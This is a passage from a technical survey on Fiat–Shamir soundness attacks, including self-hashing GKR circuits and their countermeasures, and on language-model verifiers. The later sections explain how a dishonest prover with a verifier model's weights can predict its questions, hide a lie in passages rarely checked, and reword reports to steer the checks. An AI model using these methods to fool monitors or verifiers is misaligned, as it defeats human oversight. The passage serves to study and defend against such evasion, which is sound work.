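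Dao and colleagues built a tool called Decree to catch Fiat–Shamir errors. The programmer lists the protocol's values and challenges in order, and the program stops with an error if a value is missing or a challenge comes too early. This catches a mismatch between the list and the code, but presumably not a value the programmer forgot to list.

Another approach is to combine the transcript with the proof, so that the library automatically adds each value the verifier reads from the proof to the hash. The proof system Halo2 works this way. This design would have protected Jolt's starting claims, which were part of the proof. It does not cover public inputs that reach the verifier separately, and Binius64 had this flaw even though its design centres on such a transcript.

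The verifier's program must therefore also hash any value it receives by another route, and someone has to trace every value in every equation back to when it became fixed. This is still not enough for some protocols. Khovratovich and colleagues found a way to prove false statements even when the hash includes everything it should.

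## Proof systems where Fiat–Shamir fails for every hash function

In most of the forgeries against deployed systems, the cheater solved for a value that the software had failed to hash. The attack that Khovratovich and colleagues published in January 2025 works on a widely used type of proof system even if the software hashes every value in the right order. The attacker proves a false statement about a program that itself runs the hash function, and changing the hash function does not stop the attack.

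### Hash functions inside the statement

Many modern proof systems prove statements of the form "some input makes this program produce this output". As Arnon and Yogev point out, this program has no access to the oracle in the random-oracle proof. But if a developer replaces the oracle with SHA-256, a cheater can put the code for SHA-256 into the program and have it calculate the challenge the verifier will use. The cheater can then make a false claim about the program's output that the verifier won't detect with that challenge.

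A program can have a legitimate reason to contain the hash function. Some systems use recursive proofs, which prove that a program has checked other proofs. Checking a Fiat–Shamir proof includes recomputing its challenges, so that program has to contain the hash function. This trick doesn't work against Schnorr's protocol, because its claim is about a single number y rather than a program.

### Protocols designed to fail

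Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi first showed that a scheme can be secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. In outline, one of their examples modifies a secure signature scheme so that the signer reveals the secret key if the message is a program that, when run on its own text, outputs the hash of that text. Nobody can feasibly write such a program when the hash is a random oracle, because the oracle's output for the program's text is unrelated to anything the program computes. But if the scheme uses a real hash function, an attacker can submit that function's code as the message and get the key.

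Barak's 2001 protocol has the same weakness. A prover can pass by committing to a program that prints the verifier's string, and after the Fiat–Shamir transformation the hash function is such a program. In 2003, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai constructed a three-message argument for which the transformation is unsound with every efficient hash function.

Arnon and Yogev's toy protocol illustrates what these examples have in common. The prover claims that a circuit C outputs y on some secret input. The prover fixes C and commits to the input, the verifier sends a random string ρ, and the prover opens the commitment. The verifier accepts if C's output on that input is either y or a 0 followed by ρ. The second option rarely helps a cheating prover in a live run, because the prover fixes the circuit and input before seeing ρ. When a hash function generates ρ, however, the prover can choose a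 circuit that computes ρ and outputs it after a 0.

No sensible designer would include the second rule. In 2019, James Bartusek and colleagues published a result closer to practice, about the standard way of building proofs from hash functions, but at least one component still had to be artificial. Cryptographers therefore commonly believed that such attacks did not threaten real protocols.

### The GKR protocol

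Khovratovich and colleagues attack the GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed to let a weak client check a powerful server's computation, not to make Fiat–Shamir fail.

The computation is an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers, for instance modulo a prime. The gates form layers, and each layer works on the previous layer's results. The number of layers is the circuit's depth.

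To check a list of numbers, such as the circuit's output, the verifier turns it into a polynomial called its multilinear extension. For a list of two numbers, this is the line that equals the first number at 0 and the second at 1, so the list (5, 9) gives 5 + 4X. Longer lists need more variables (ten for a list of 1,024 numbers), and the polynomial has degree at most one in each. Different lists give polynomials that agree at only a small share of points.

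The protocol works backwards from the output:

1. The prover states the output, and the verifier evaluates the output's polynomial at a random point r.
2. The value at r equals a large sum over the numbers in the previous layer. Sumcheck reduces the claim about this sum to a claim about the previous layer's polynomial at a new random point.
3. The parties repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, whose polynomial the verifier can evaluate without help.

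Many applications also have a witness w, an extra input that is secret or too long to send. The prover first sends a short commitment to w and, at the end, proves that the committed polynomial has the required value at one point. This version is an argument because it relies on a short commitment. To save time, the verifier stores only a digest of the circuit, typically a hash of its description.

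In the Fiat–Shamir version, the first challenge r is the hash of the circuit's digest, the public input, the claimed output and the commitment to w. The hash therefore covers the full claim, as strong Fiat–Shamir requires.

The prover never commits to the numbers in the intermediate layers. This is one of the protocol's main attractions, but it also lets the attacker have the circuit run the hash function without committing to the steps.

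### A circuit that computes its own challenge

The attacker builds a circuit C* that has a witness w but no public input, and falsely claims that some witness makes it output (0, 0). The circuit treats w as the digest of a circuit and does the following:

1. It computes α, the commitment that a prover would send for w.
2. It computes γ = h(w, (0, 0), α), where h is the Fiat–Shamir hash function.
3. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

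The two outputs always differ by 1, so no witness makes both of them zero.

To make γ equal the verifier's challenge r, the attacker finishes the circuit C*, computes its digest, and supplies that digest as the witness w. The verifier computes r by hashing the digest of C*, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment α. The circuit computes γ by hashing the same three values, so γ = r. The attacker can't write r or the digest into the circuit itself, because that would change the digest and therefore r.

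Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 97 and the hash is 41. The circuit's real output is then (41, 40), which gives the line 41 − X. The claimed output (0, 0) gives a line that is 0 everywhere. The two lines meet only at X = 41, which is where the verifier evaluates the claimed output. Both lines are 0 there, so the claim that goes into the first sumcheck is true. The attacker can follow the protocol honestly from then on, and the verifier accepts every time.

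In the earlier sumcheck example, a cheater that knew the challenge would be 10 chose a false line that met the true one at 10. Here the false line stays at 0, and the circuit moves the true line to meet it.

The attack is consistent with the soundness proof of the live protocol. A live verifier draws r only after the attacker has fixed the circuit and committed to the witness, which determines the real output. The probability that r hits the one point where the two lines meet is then 1/97, or about 2^(-128) if the numbers have 128 bits. With the hash function, the attacker succeeds on the first attempt, so longer challenges would not help.

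### Hiding the flaw in an ordinary circuit

A reviewer might wonder why anyone would prove something about C*, so Khovratovich and colleagues show how to hide the attack in a circuit with a legitimate purpose. They start with almost any circuit C, an input x* and a false output y*, and build a new circuit that gives the same output as C for every input and witness. An attacker can still convince the verifier that the new circuit outputs y* for x*.

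The new circuit first computes C's real output y. It then computes a number γ and passes four values, (γ, γ − 1, y, y*), to a final step that works like a switch. For inputs (a, b, c, d), the switch computes

(a − b)·(c − d) + d.

Since γ and γ − 1 differ by 1, the switch returns c, which is the correct output y. If the first two values were both 0, it would return d, which is y*. For example, suppose the correct output is 12, the attacker wants 80, and γ is 41. The switch computes (41 − 40)·(12 − 80) + 80 = 12. If the first two values were both 0, the result would be 80.

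The attacker claims the output is y* and pretends the switch received (0, 0, y, y*). This makes the claim about the switch true, so the attacker can prove it honestly. The protocol then reduces this claim to one about the polynomial of these four values at a new point r′.

The values that entered the switch have a different polynomial. The two polynomials differ by (γ − z₁) times a product of other factors, where z₁ is the first coordinate of the point, so they agree wherever z₁ = γ. The circuit therefore has to set γ to the first coordinate of r′. It finds that coordinate by simulating the attacker's proof for the switch, including all the hashes, with its own digest as the witness. The simulation uses zeros in the first two places, so it doesn't need γ.

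At r′, the false values and the real ones give the same result, and the rest of the proof is again honest. Testing the circuit on sample inputs cannot reveal the problem, because its outputs are always correct. Soundness can therefore depend on how the circuit is written, even among circuits that compute the same function. Khovratovich and colleagues add that programmers can deliberately make a circuit's workings hard to read.

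### Depth and the choice of circuit

The basic attack needs a proof system that supports circuits deep enough to compute both the commitment and the hash, so the permitted depth must be at least the sum of their depths plus a small constant. The hidden version also needs the depth of the original circuit, and its simulation runs the hash function several times in succession. The original circuit must also be admissible, meaning that its witness is at least as long as a circuit digest. A 256-bit digest fits into two 128-bit numbers, so this requirement excludes few circuits of practical interest.

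The attacker must also be able to choose the circuit after learning the hash function and the parameters of the commitment. Cryptographers call soundness against such a prover adaptive soundness. If the verifier accepts proofs about only one circuit, written by someone trustworthy, the attacker can't use C* or a circuit with a hidden flaw. Khovratovich and colleagues also see no way to attack the very simple circuits that some systems use GKR for, such as one that multiplies a long list of numbers.

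Fixing the circuit in advance does not always prevent the attack. If the fixed circuit simulates a general-purpose computer, the attacker can supply the malicious program as the witness. The program calculates γ from its own code, which it obtains using a variant of a quine (a program that outputs its own code). The fixed circuit would have to be extremely deep, so this attack is mainly of theoretical interest.

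A more efficient attack targets a fixed circuit that reads the description of another circuit from the witness and evaluates it. The attacker's circuit is then part of the committed data, which seems to bring the circularity back. The attacker can avoid this when the commitment is additive, meaning that the commitment to the whole witness is the sum of the commitments to its parts. The attacker puts the commitment to the circuit's description in the other part of the witness, where it replaces the digest. Khovratovich and colleagues could not directly attack the commitments common in STARKs this way, but many newer systems commit to several pieces separately, which makes the attack possible again. To protect a circuit that can evaluate others, a designer would have to make sure that no part of the witness can describe the hash and commitment calculations.

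### Statements that a program generates

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026), a preprint from August, extends the attack beyond GKR, which is unusual in leaving the intermediate values uncommitted. The extended attack applies to systems that do not take the statement directly from the prover. In these systems, software converts a program into a set of equations for the proof system to work on. The usual format is R1CS, in which each equation requires the product of two linear expressions to equal a third.

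Hashing the program but not the equations leaves room for forgery. Although the program determines the equations, it can compute the challenge and use it to influence them. In the earlier forgery for the equation a + c·v = b, the cheater chose v last because the hash omitted it. Here the prover first chooses the a and b it will send. The program, which contains the hash function, then calculates c and generates, as part of the statement, the v that solves the equation.

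Fenzi shows that this attack works if the conversion is expressive enough and the attacker controls the program. The attack applies to any protocol in which a cheater can prepare an acceptable transcript before the statement is bound. These protocols include variants of Spartan and Aurora, two well-known proof systems for R1CS.

The proposed repair derives the first challenge from the generated equations instead of from the program. Fenzi proves that, with this repair, the system's soundness reduces to that of the underlying protocol for statements that no program generates.

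### Disagreement about the practical danger

Khovratovich and colleagues call their result very concerning, because it raises doubts about every other protocol that uses Fiat–Shamir for general computations. They told Polyhedra, the company behind the GKR-based system Expander, which added countermeasures. (The missing public inputs that OtterSec reported in Expander a year later were a separate coding fault.)

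In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the attack will lead to practical ones. He calls the vulnerable situations slightly less weird than earlier ones but "still highly contrived". But he considers the attack the most interesting result in its area and says that it makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible. Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample had already ruled out a proof that covers all arguments, and the new result goes further because it works against a protocol that people use.

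Gjøsteen (2025), in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, suggests that the attack may not be much of a problem as long as people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, though he isn't sure of this interpretation. He thinks the attack may not break anything in current use. He then asks how anyone would know that the circuits are independent, and answers ironically that everyone in the field is an honest expert. He also stresses that the result has no bearing on traditional applications of Fiat–Shamir, such as signatures.

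How reassuring the word "contrived" is depends on who writes the circuit. A company that proves statements about its own, carefully reviewed circuit is at little risk from the known attacks. But a service that accepts circuits or programs from strangers cannot assume they are natural, because an attacker will contrive one if the attack is worthwhile. Schneier's and Gjøsteen's comments also predate Fenzi's preprint by about a year. The preprint describes the use of programs as a trend in modern proof systems and notes that the programs often come from an adversary.

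### Making the hash too deep for the circuit

As a countermeasure, Khovratovich and colleagues suggest keeping the circuits too weak to compute the hash function. Designers could use a deeper hash function, for example by applying one many times in succession, or make the circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on systems that do this, but leave open whether such systems are secure.

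Arnon and Yogev consider this approach highly impractical. The verifier must also compute the hash function, so if hashing took more work than the circuit, checking the proof would take longer than running the computation. Recursive proofs would be especially difficult, because each circuit must contain the verifier of another proof. Arnon and Yogev also object that a hash function can be hard to compute in general but easy on the particular inputs that an attacker chooses.

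Restricting the attacker to shallow circuits would not restore a general guarantee either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that if very shallow circuits can compute a suitable collision-resistant hash function, then every efficient Fiat–Shamir hash function fails for some argument system. The cheating prover needs only a constant-depth circuit.

### A puzzle between the message and the challenge

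Arnon and Yogev propose a different transformation, called XFS, which leaves the hash function fast but requires the prover to solve a puzzle before it can compute a challenge. For a three-message protocol, it works as follows:

1. The prover fixes the circuit, the claim and its first message, and hashes them to obtain a puzzle z.
2. It finds a solution s, which takes more work than evaluating the circuit.
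3. It hashes the same data again together with s, and the result is the challenge.
4. It computes its answer and publishes s with the rest of the proof. The verifier can check s quickly.

A circuit like C* can still calculate z, but it is too small to solve the puzzle. The attacker has more time, so it could solve the puzzle outside the circuit and try to pass s in through the witness. But z depends on the commitment to the witness, so the attacker has to fix the witness before it learns the puzzle. Changing the witness to include s would produce a different puzzle.

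The proof of work that some STARK systems use would not be hard enough to stop an attacker, because a single guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a hash with 20 leading zero bits. The attacker could put a guess into the witness and try new witnesses until a guess was right.

Arnon and Yogev instead design a puzzle that is almost impossible to solve by luck. The prover must build a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value commits to all the entries at the bottom. Each entry contains z and its position number. The prover then hashes z and the top value to select λ entries at random, and shows that each is consistent with the top value. A prover who fills in only half of the entries correctly passes this check with probability about 2^(-λ).

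In the random-oracle model, if an attacker makes t₁ hash evaluations before it sees the puzzle and t₂ afterwards, and t₂ is at most a quarter of the puzzle's difficulty ℓ, it succeeds with probability at most (t₁ + t₂ + 1)/2^λ. With λ = 128, an attacker that makes 2^60 evaluations in advance has a chance of at most about 2^(-68).

### The model in which the puzzle works

A security proof in the usual random-oracle model cannot show whether XFS helps, because the ordinary transformation is already secure there. Arnon and Yogev use a modified model in which circuits may contain gates that call the oracle. The attack on the toy protocol with ordinary Fiat–Shamir works in this model. They prove that XFS is secure in the same model for three-message protocols that meet certain conditions. One condition is that a witness can be extracted from a successful prover's first message and its record of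 oracle queries.

The proof does not cover GKR, which has many rounds. Arnon and Yogev leave protocols with more than three messages for later work. GKR also needs a short description of the circuit that the verifier can use, and a circuit whose gates call a random oracle cannot have one. Arnon and Yogev argue that XFS should still stop the known attack, because the attack does not use this description and only requires that the circuit can compute the hash.

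Some artificial attacks remain possible. The stronger version of Barak's protocol lets the committed program run for so long that no practical puzzle could take longer. In the attack by Bartusek and colleagues, the system's other hash function accepts a short proof that the Fiat–Shamir hash gives a certain output, so no circuit needs to compute that output. A real hash function may also have weaknesses that the model leaves out.

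### Hash functions with a proof of security

Theorists have also looked for hash functions that make Fiat–Shamir sound without a random oracle. In an interactive proof of a false claim, whatever first message α the cheater sends, they could answer only a small share of the challenges, called the bad challenges for α. The hash function needs to be correlation-intractable for the relation between first messages and their bad challenges, meaning that no feasible computation can find an α whose hash is a bad challenge for α.

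No hash function can have this property for every such relation if its inputs can be as long as its key. One counterexample is the relation that defines the "bad" output for each input k as whatever the function with key k returns on k. An attacker who knows the key can submit it as the input and get the bad output. Researchers therefore build hash functions for particular classes of relations.

The property is less useful for arguments. A short commitment has many possible openings, so almost every challenge may be bad for one of them, even if nobody can find that opening. Because Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample is an argument, it left open whether a single hash function could work for all three-message proofs. Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues consider it highly believable that such a function exists, but their paper *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof?* shows that no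 security proof that treats the attacker as a black box can derive this from a standard cryptographic assumption.

Later results rely on stronger assumptions or cover specific protocols. In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues construct a hash function that makes Fiat–Shamir sound for sumcheck and for the original GKR protocol. Their proof assumes that learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, is very hard. For a circuit with S gates, depth D and N input bits, the verifier's running time is roughly proportional to D + N and grows slowly with S.

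This result is consistent with the 2025 attack because it covers circuits with a regular structure whose whole input the verifier can read. The attack concerns the version with a committed witness, which practical systems usually need. Khovratovich and colleagues note that work on provably secure hash functions has focused on computations with no witness or a limited one, partly because there is a known barrier to proving from standard assumptions that short arguments for all of NP are secure.

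*Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) gives a result that covers all of NP. In Silvio Micali's construction, the prover commits to a long proof, and the hash function selects a few positions for the verifier to read. With some commitment schemes, this construction is unsound for every hash function. Guan and Yogev use a special commitment that binds even an unlimited prover to a short digest of the long proof. The digest contains enough information to determine the verifier's decision, so for a false statement, each commitment has only a few challenges that would make the verifier accept. A correlation-intractable hash function based on learning with errors can avoid those challenges.

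Therefore, no attack can break Micali's construction for every choice of its components. But the only known way to build the special commitment needs strong assumptions. The result is also not adaptive, so it does not protect a verifier that lets the prover choose the statement after seeing the hash function.

Developers who use fast hash functions such as SHA-256 still have no comparable proof for general circuits. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (October 2026) analyses a GKR-based system for checking changes to a large table of records, and a computer has verified the central part of the argument. The analysis assumes random challenges. The paper cites the 2025 attack but leaves open whether the challenges the software derives from its transcript are uniform and independent.

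## Neural-network verifiers whose weights the prover has

A language model can also act as the verifier, by questioning another model about its work or judging the answers. The verifier's program then consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The prover may have these weights because the developer published them, someone stole them, or the prover and verifier are copies of the same model. A soundness bound would hold even against such a prover, but language models have no proven bound, so how much the weights help a cheating prover depends on how the verifier chooses its questions.

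### How a language model produces a question

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses its weights and the context, which is all the text so far, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context.

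Suppose the probabilities for the first word of a question are 0.5 for "Why", 0.3 for "How" and 0.2 for "Where". The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 from a seeded pseudorandom generator. A number below 0.5 gives "Why", one between 0.5 and 0.8 gives "How", and a higher one gives "Where". For example, 0.62 gives "How".

Operators can adjust the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. Top-p truncation keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to cover, say, 95% of the probability. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding and needs no seed.

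### What the weights and the seed reveal

A prover that has the weights and the context can compute the probability of any question by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The exact wording is usually hard to guess. For example, a question of 20 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about one in a million. But the prover mostly needs to know what the question will test, and thousands of wordings may test the same passage.

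If the model answers with a single number, the prover can compute the whole distribution. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) did this for 18 families of models with public weights, asking the models for a random integer between 1 and N. For each integer, he multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include that of "17". For N = 100, this takes at most 200 short runs of the model. He checked the method against 5,000 sampled answers from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with N = 30. Among valid answers, the most likely number, 15, had a computed probability of 57.9% and came up in 58.7% of the samples.

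Models that generate long reasoning before a question are harder to analyse, since many lines of reasoning can lead to the same question. The prover can still run its copy repeatedly and count how often each passage comes up. If a passage never comes up in 1,000 runs, the probability that it comes up in a given run is very likely below 0.3%.

The prover can't learn from any of this which number the sampler will draw, but if it also has the seed, it can reproduce the question itself. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for repeatable model runs, reports 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics chip in which every token and every score matched exactly. *DiFR* (2025) uses this repeatability to check companies that run models for customers. When a trusted copy of the model runs with the same seed, the company has very little freedom in which tokens it can honestly return.

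The prover's copy must also use the same sampling software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example in which truncation leaves only one possible token. Some programs then skip the random draw, while others use up a random number anyway, so two copies with the same seed can end up using different random numbers for later tokens. Such details may delay a prover, but an operator can't rely on them as secrets because they are part of the program.

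Under greedy decoding, the verifier's question depends only on the weights and the context, not on the seed. The prover can therefore run its own copy of the verifier and read the question in advance, as with any deterministic verifier.

Greedy decoding doesn't always give the same text twice. Computers round the results of additions, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order from one that handles a single request. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token has the highest score when two scores are nearly equal. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B answered a prompt run alone and the same prompt run in a batch of eight identical copies, and the two answers differed from the 58th token on. In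 three larger batches, the answer was the same as when the prompt ran alone.

These variations are a poor substitute for random coins. Ansari ran many of his tests on two machines, which gave the same number in 93.6% of 125 comparisons under greedy decoding. A prover with a different machine would therefore have predicted most answers correctly. It could also try several batch sizes and prepare for each result. The variation also depends on the server's other work, so a prover that can send its own requests may be able to influence it.

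### When a more capable prover predicts better

Without the weights, a prover has to infer the verifier's tendencies from its past behaviour or from similar models. A more capable prover might do this better, but the available evidence is indirect and not very favourable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 model configurations behaved in nine evaluations and tested ways to predict the results. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school subject when a user objected. They scored each prediction method by its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

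When models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. Using the average of other models' self-reports as the prediction raised the correlation to 0.35, and using the average of their measured behaviour raised it to 0.53. Large, recent models were not detectably better at self-prediction than smaller ones, though the study couldn't rule out a small improvement. The models predicted rates of behaviour across situations, which is a different task from predicting a verifier's next question.

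Even so, the results suggest that a prover should measure a model's behavior rather than rely on the model's own prediction of it. A prover that is a copy of the verifier has the right weights but may still be unable to predict what the verifier will do. It has to run the copy in the right context. When Blandfort and Pawar ran models on newly written scenarios that resembled the evaluation, the correlation was only 0.14.

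A prover with the weights and the full context can compute or estimate the distribution of the verifier's questions with ordinary software. It needs enough computing power to run the verifier, but being more capable than the verifier helps little with this. If the seed is secret and strong, no prover, however capable, can guess the question more often than the most likely question comes up. That limit was about 58% for Qwen3-0.6B in Ansari's check, and it is 1% for a uniformly random choice among 100 passages. A more capable prover may still make better use of the distribution, by placing its lies where questions rarely fall or by writing text that changes which questions are likely.

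### The passage least likely to be checked

Suppose a prover writes a report with 100 passages, exactly one of them false, and that checking the false passage always exposes it. The verifier checks one passage, picking passage j with probability p_j, so a lie in passage j is caught with probability p_j. A prover that knows the distribution puts the lie where p_j is smallest, so the soundness error is 1 − min p_j.

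The 100 probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/100, and it equals 1/100 only if all are equal. A tiny bias can be enough to ruin the check. If the verifier never picks passage 100 and chooses fairly among the other 99, it loses only 0.015 bits of min-entropy, yet the liar always escapes. (The min-entropy bound agrees. It gives an error of 1 here, because even a fair choice misses the lie 99% of the time.)

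If an honest mistake is equally likely to be in any passage, the verifier finds it with probability 1/100, however biased its choices are. A test on accidental errors can therefore fail to reveal that the verifier would never catch a deliberate liar.

Language models are far from fair at choosing numbers. Ansari compared 15 base models, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained by their developers to follow instructions, and found that the further training made the choice less even in all 15 pairs. Unevenness can be measured as the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the choice fair. For Gemma-3-4b with N = 30, this share rose from 13.5% to 96.6%, close to the maximum possible, because the instruction-trained version put almost all its probability on 17.

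Knowing which numbers models avoid helps a liar more than knowing their favourites. Instruction-trained models almost never chose 1 or N, and they chose multiples of ten at most about an eighth as often as a uniform random choice would. Models from several developers shared these habits, but when the range went above ten, fewer than half of the instruction-trained models shared any one favourite. A liar without the weights could therefore use passage 1, 50 or 100 and have a good chance of avoiding a check. However, Ansari asked only for bare numbers, and a model given real passages may choose differently.

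Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested a task closer to verification. They told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, and to pick each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit them. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C about 70% of the time, server B about 30%, and A and D hardly ever. An attacker who chose the least inspected server would have succeeded 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 75% against a patrol that picked each server equally often at random.

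The attacker in this calculation only counted the verifier's past choices and did not have its weights. A prover with the weights can find the weak spot before the first real question, instead of waiting for 1,024 of them.

Changing the sampler's settings does not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, but the choices still failed statistical tests of fairness and more answers became unusable. Top-p truncation can be worse for a verifier, because it may reduce a small probability to exactly zero. Showing the model its earlier choices made its picks of numbers from 0 to 9 more even overall, but Gemini 2.5 Pro then tended to avoid recent numbers, which makes the next question somewhat easier to predict for a prover that has seen the earlier ones.

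### Questions that depend on the prover's text

So far the distribution has been fixed while the prover chose where to lie. But the verifier reads the prover's report before it asks anything, so the report is part of the verifier's context and affects every probability. The prover can therefore change the distribution by rewording the report.

Even the order of a list can have this effect. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire", and it preferred "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", it preferred "left" and "right". Nobody in this experiment was trying to steer the model. A prover with the weights could do so systematically:

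1. It writes many versions of its report that contain the same lie, with different wording, order and emphasis.
2. It runs its copy of the verifier on each version and estimates how likely a question about the lie is.
3. It submits the version with the lowest probability.

This resembles the search for a favourable hash in the Fiat–Shamir transformation, except that the prover doesn't have the seed, so it learns only how likely each question is and not the actual challenge. That can still be enough if it finds a version for which the probability of a question that would expose it is close to zero.

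The sampler's randomness does not prevent this. The random numbers are independent of the report, but the weights and the report together determine which numbers lead to which question. In the earlier example, a change in wording that raises the probability of "Why" from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the same number, 0.62, produce "Why" instead of "How". In a public-coin protocol, the challenge consists of independent coin flips, so the prover's text has no influence on it. A private-coin verifier's questions may also depend on the prover's earlier messages, but its soundness proof covers every message the prover could send.

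Some recent systems are built around this dependence. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, defends an answer to a multiple-choice question by breaking its argument into three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, picks the claim that looks most suspicious and asks about it, for up to 12 rounds in most set-ups. The verifier can accept or reject at any point. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier, Haiku accepted an unchanged answer for 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 percentage points lower.

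Choosing the most suspicious claim makes sense when the prover makes honest mistakes, but a dishonest prover can try to make the false claim look ordinary and some true claim look doubtful. Sedoc and colleagues hide the verifier's reasoning from the prover, partly so that the prover can't tailor its answers to how the verifier decides. A prover with the weights could get around much of this by running its own copy of the verifier. Sedoc and colleagues don't claim formal soundness for their protocol.

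### Drawing the choice outside the model

The simplest remedy is to let other software make the random choice. After the prover has fixed its report, a program draws a number u between 0 and 1 from a secure source and selects passage ⌊100u⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. If u is 0.6394, the verifier must ask about passage 64. The model only words the question. Every passage has a 1% chance of selection, and the prover can't change that by using the weights or rewriting the report.

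The prover must not control the list of passages either. If it could split the true parts of its report until there were 1,000 passages and keep the lie in one of them, the chance of selecting the lie would fall to 0.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' conference example, the organizer therefore writes the full list of requirements before the dialogue starts.

Asking the model to make up its own randomness is weaker. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instructs a model to write a random string and then base its choice on that string. This may spread the choices more evenly, but the string comes from the same weights and context, so the prover can run the procedure on its copy and look for neglected passages. Gu and colleagues found that models favoured certain seeds when they had to choose one themselves.

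Models are much better at using randomness that someone else supplies. When Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt and asked for a choice based on it, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed a fairness test for the digits 0 to 9, and the two smallest failed. Letting a model write and run its own code was less reliable. Gemini's code usually called a standard random function, but the results repeated, apparently because the system that ran the code started from the same seed each time. Telling the model to use the current time as the seed improved the spread of results, but it would be a poor choice against a cheating prover, which would have relatively few seeds to try if it knew roughly when the code ran.

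A verifier that chooses every question at random uses most of them on passages that are obviously fine. Zhang and colleagues describe a compromise in which each round is a random check with a fixed probability, and otherwise the verifier may follow up whatever seems suspicious. If that probability is one half and the checks are drawn from a complete list of 100 requirements, each round exposes a violation with probability at least 0.5%, even if the prover steers every follow-up question away from it. External randomness must also decide which kind of question to ask, or the prover could influence that choice.

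### Verifiers trained against provers

Researchers have also tried to train verifiers that resist dishonest provers, rather than correct the choices of a finished language model. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021) introduced prover–verifier games. A prover network sends one message, and a verifier network learns to decide from it whether a claim is true. The verifier sends no questions for the prover to predict, and this form of the game can handle only problems in NP. Anil and colleagues showed that training could produce robust ways of checking proofs, but warned that a system might behave unexpectedly if deployed before training had settled.

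In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the same game to language models, with several rounds of reinforcement learning. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool with adversarial answers. The main aim was to make solutions easier for people to read. The verifier still sent the prover no questions.

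Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They showed that a prover and verifier form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are approximately at an equilibrium of a Stackelberg game in which the verifier moves first. In such a game, the first player fixes a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. The verifier's strategy corresponds to its weights, which determine the probability of each question, but it doesn't include the coins of a particular run. The theorem therefore already assumes a prover that can choose the best reply to the weights.

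Finding such an equilibrium is difficult. The verifier has to do well on the worst input, but ordinary training improves average performance. The prover must also be updated much faster than the verifier so that it can find its best reply each time the verifier changes.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices were isomorphic. The verifier was too limited to solve the problem reliably alone, but when it could question the prover, it learned to classify nearly all pairs correctly. They attribute this to a simple strategy in which the verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and the prover has to find a matching vertex in the other. The verifier cannot use this strategy in the one-message game, where it sends no messages, and accuracy did not improve there.

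The second experiment used language models to check computer programs. Each programming problem came with a correct solution and one with a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. The multi-round protocols with one and two provers raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

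These results show that weaker models can learn to get useful information from stronger ones. The results do not establish a soundness error, which would also have to cover a new prover that studies the finished verifier's weights. Hammond and Adam-Day also left out some of the more advanced training methods they recommended on theoretical grounds, and they say their work should not yet be taken as a guarantee of safety.

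### Wrong answers accepted whatever the coins

A verifier can ask an unpredictable question and still accept a false answer because it misjudges the answer. If some wrong answer passes for every question and every seed, the soundness error is 1 even though the prover has predicted nothing. A prover that has the weights can also use them to look for wrong answers that pass, by testing candidates on its own copy of the verifier, even if the seed is secret.

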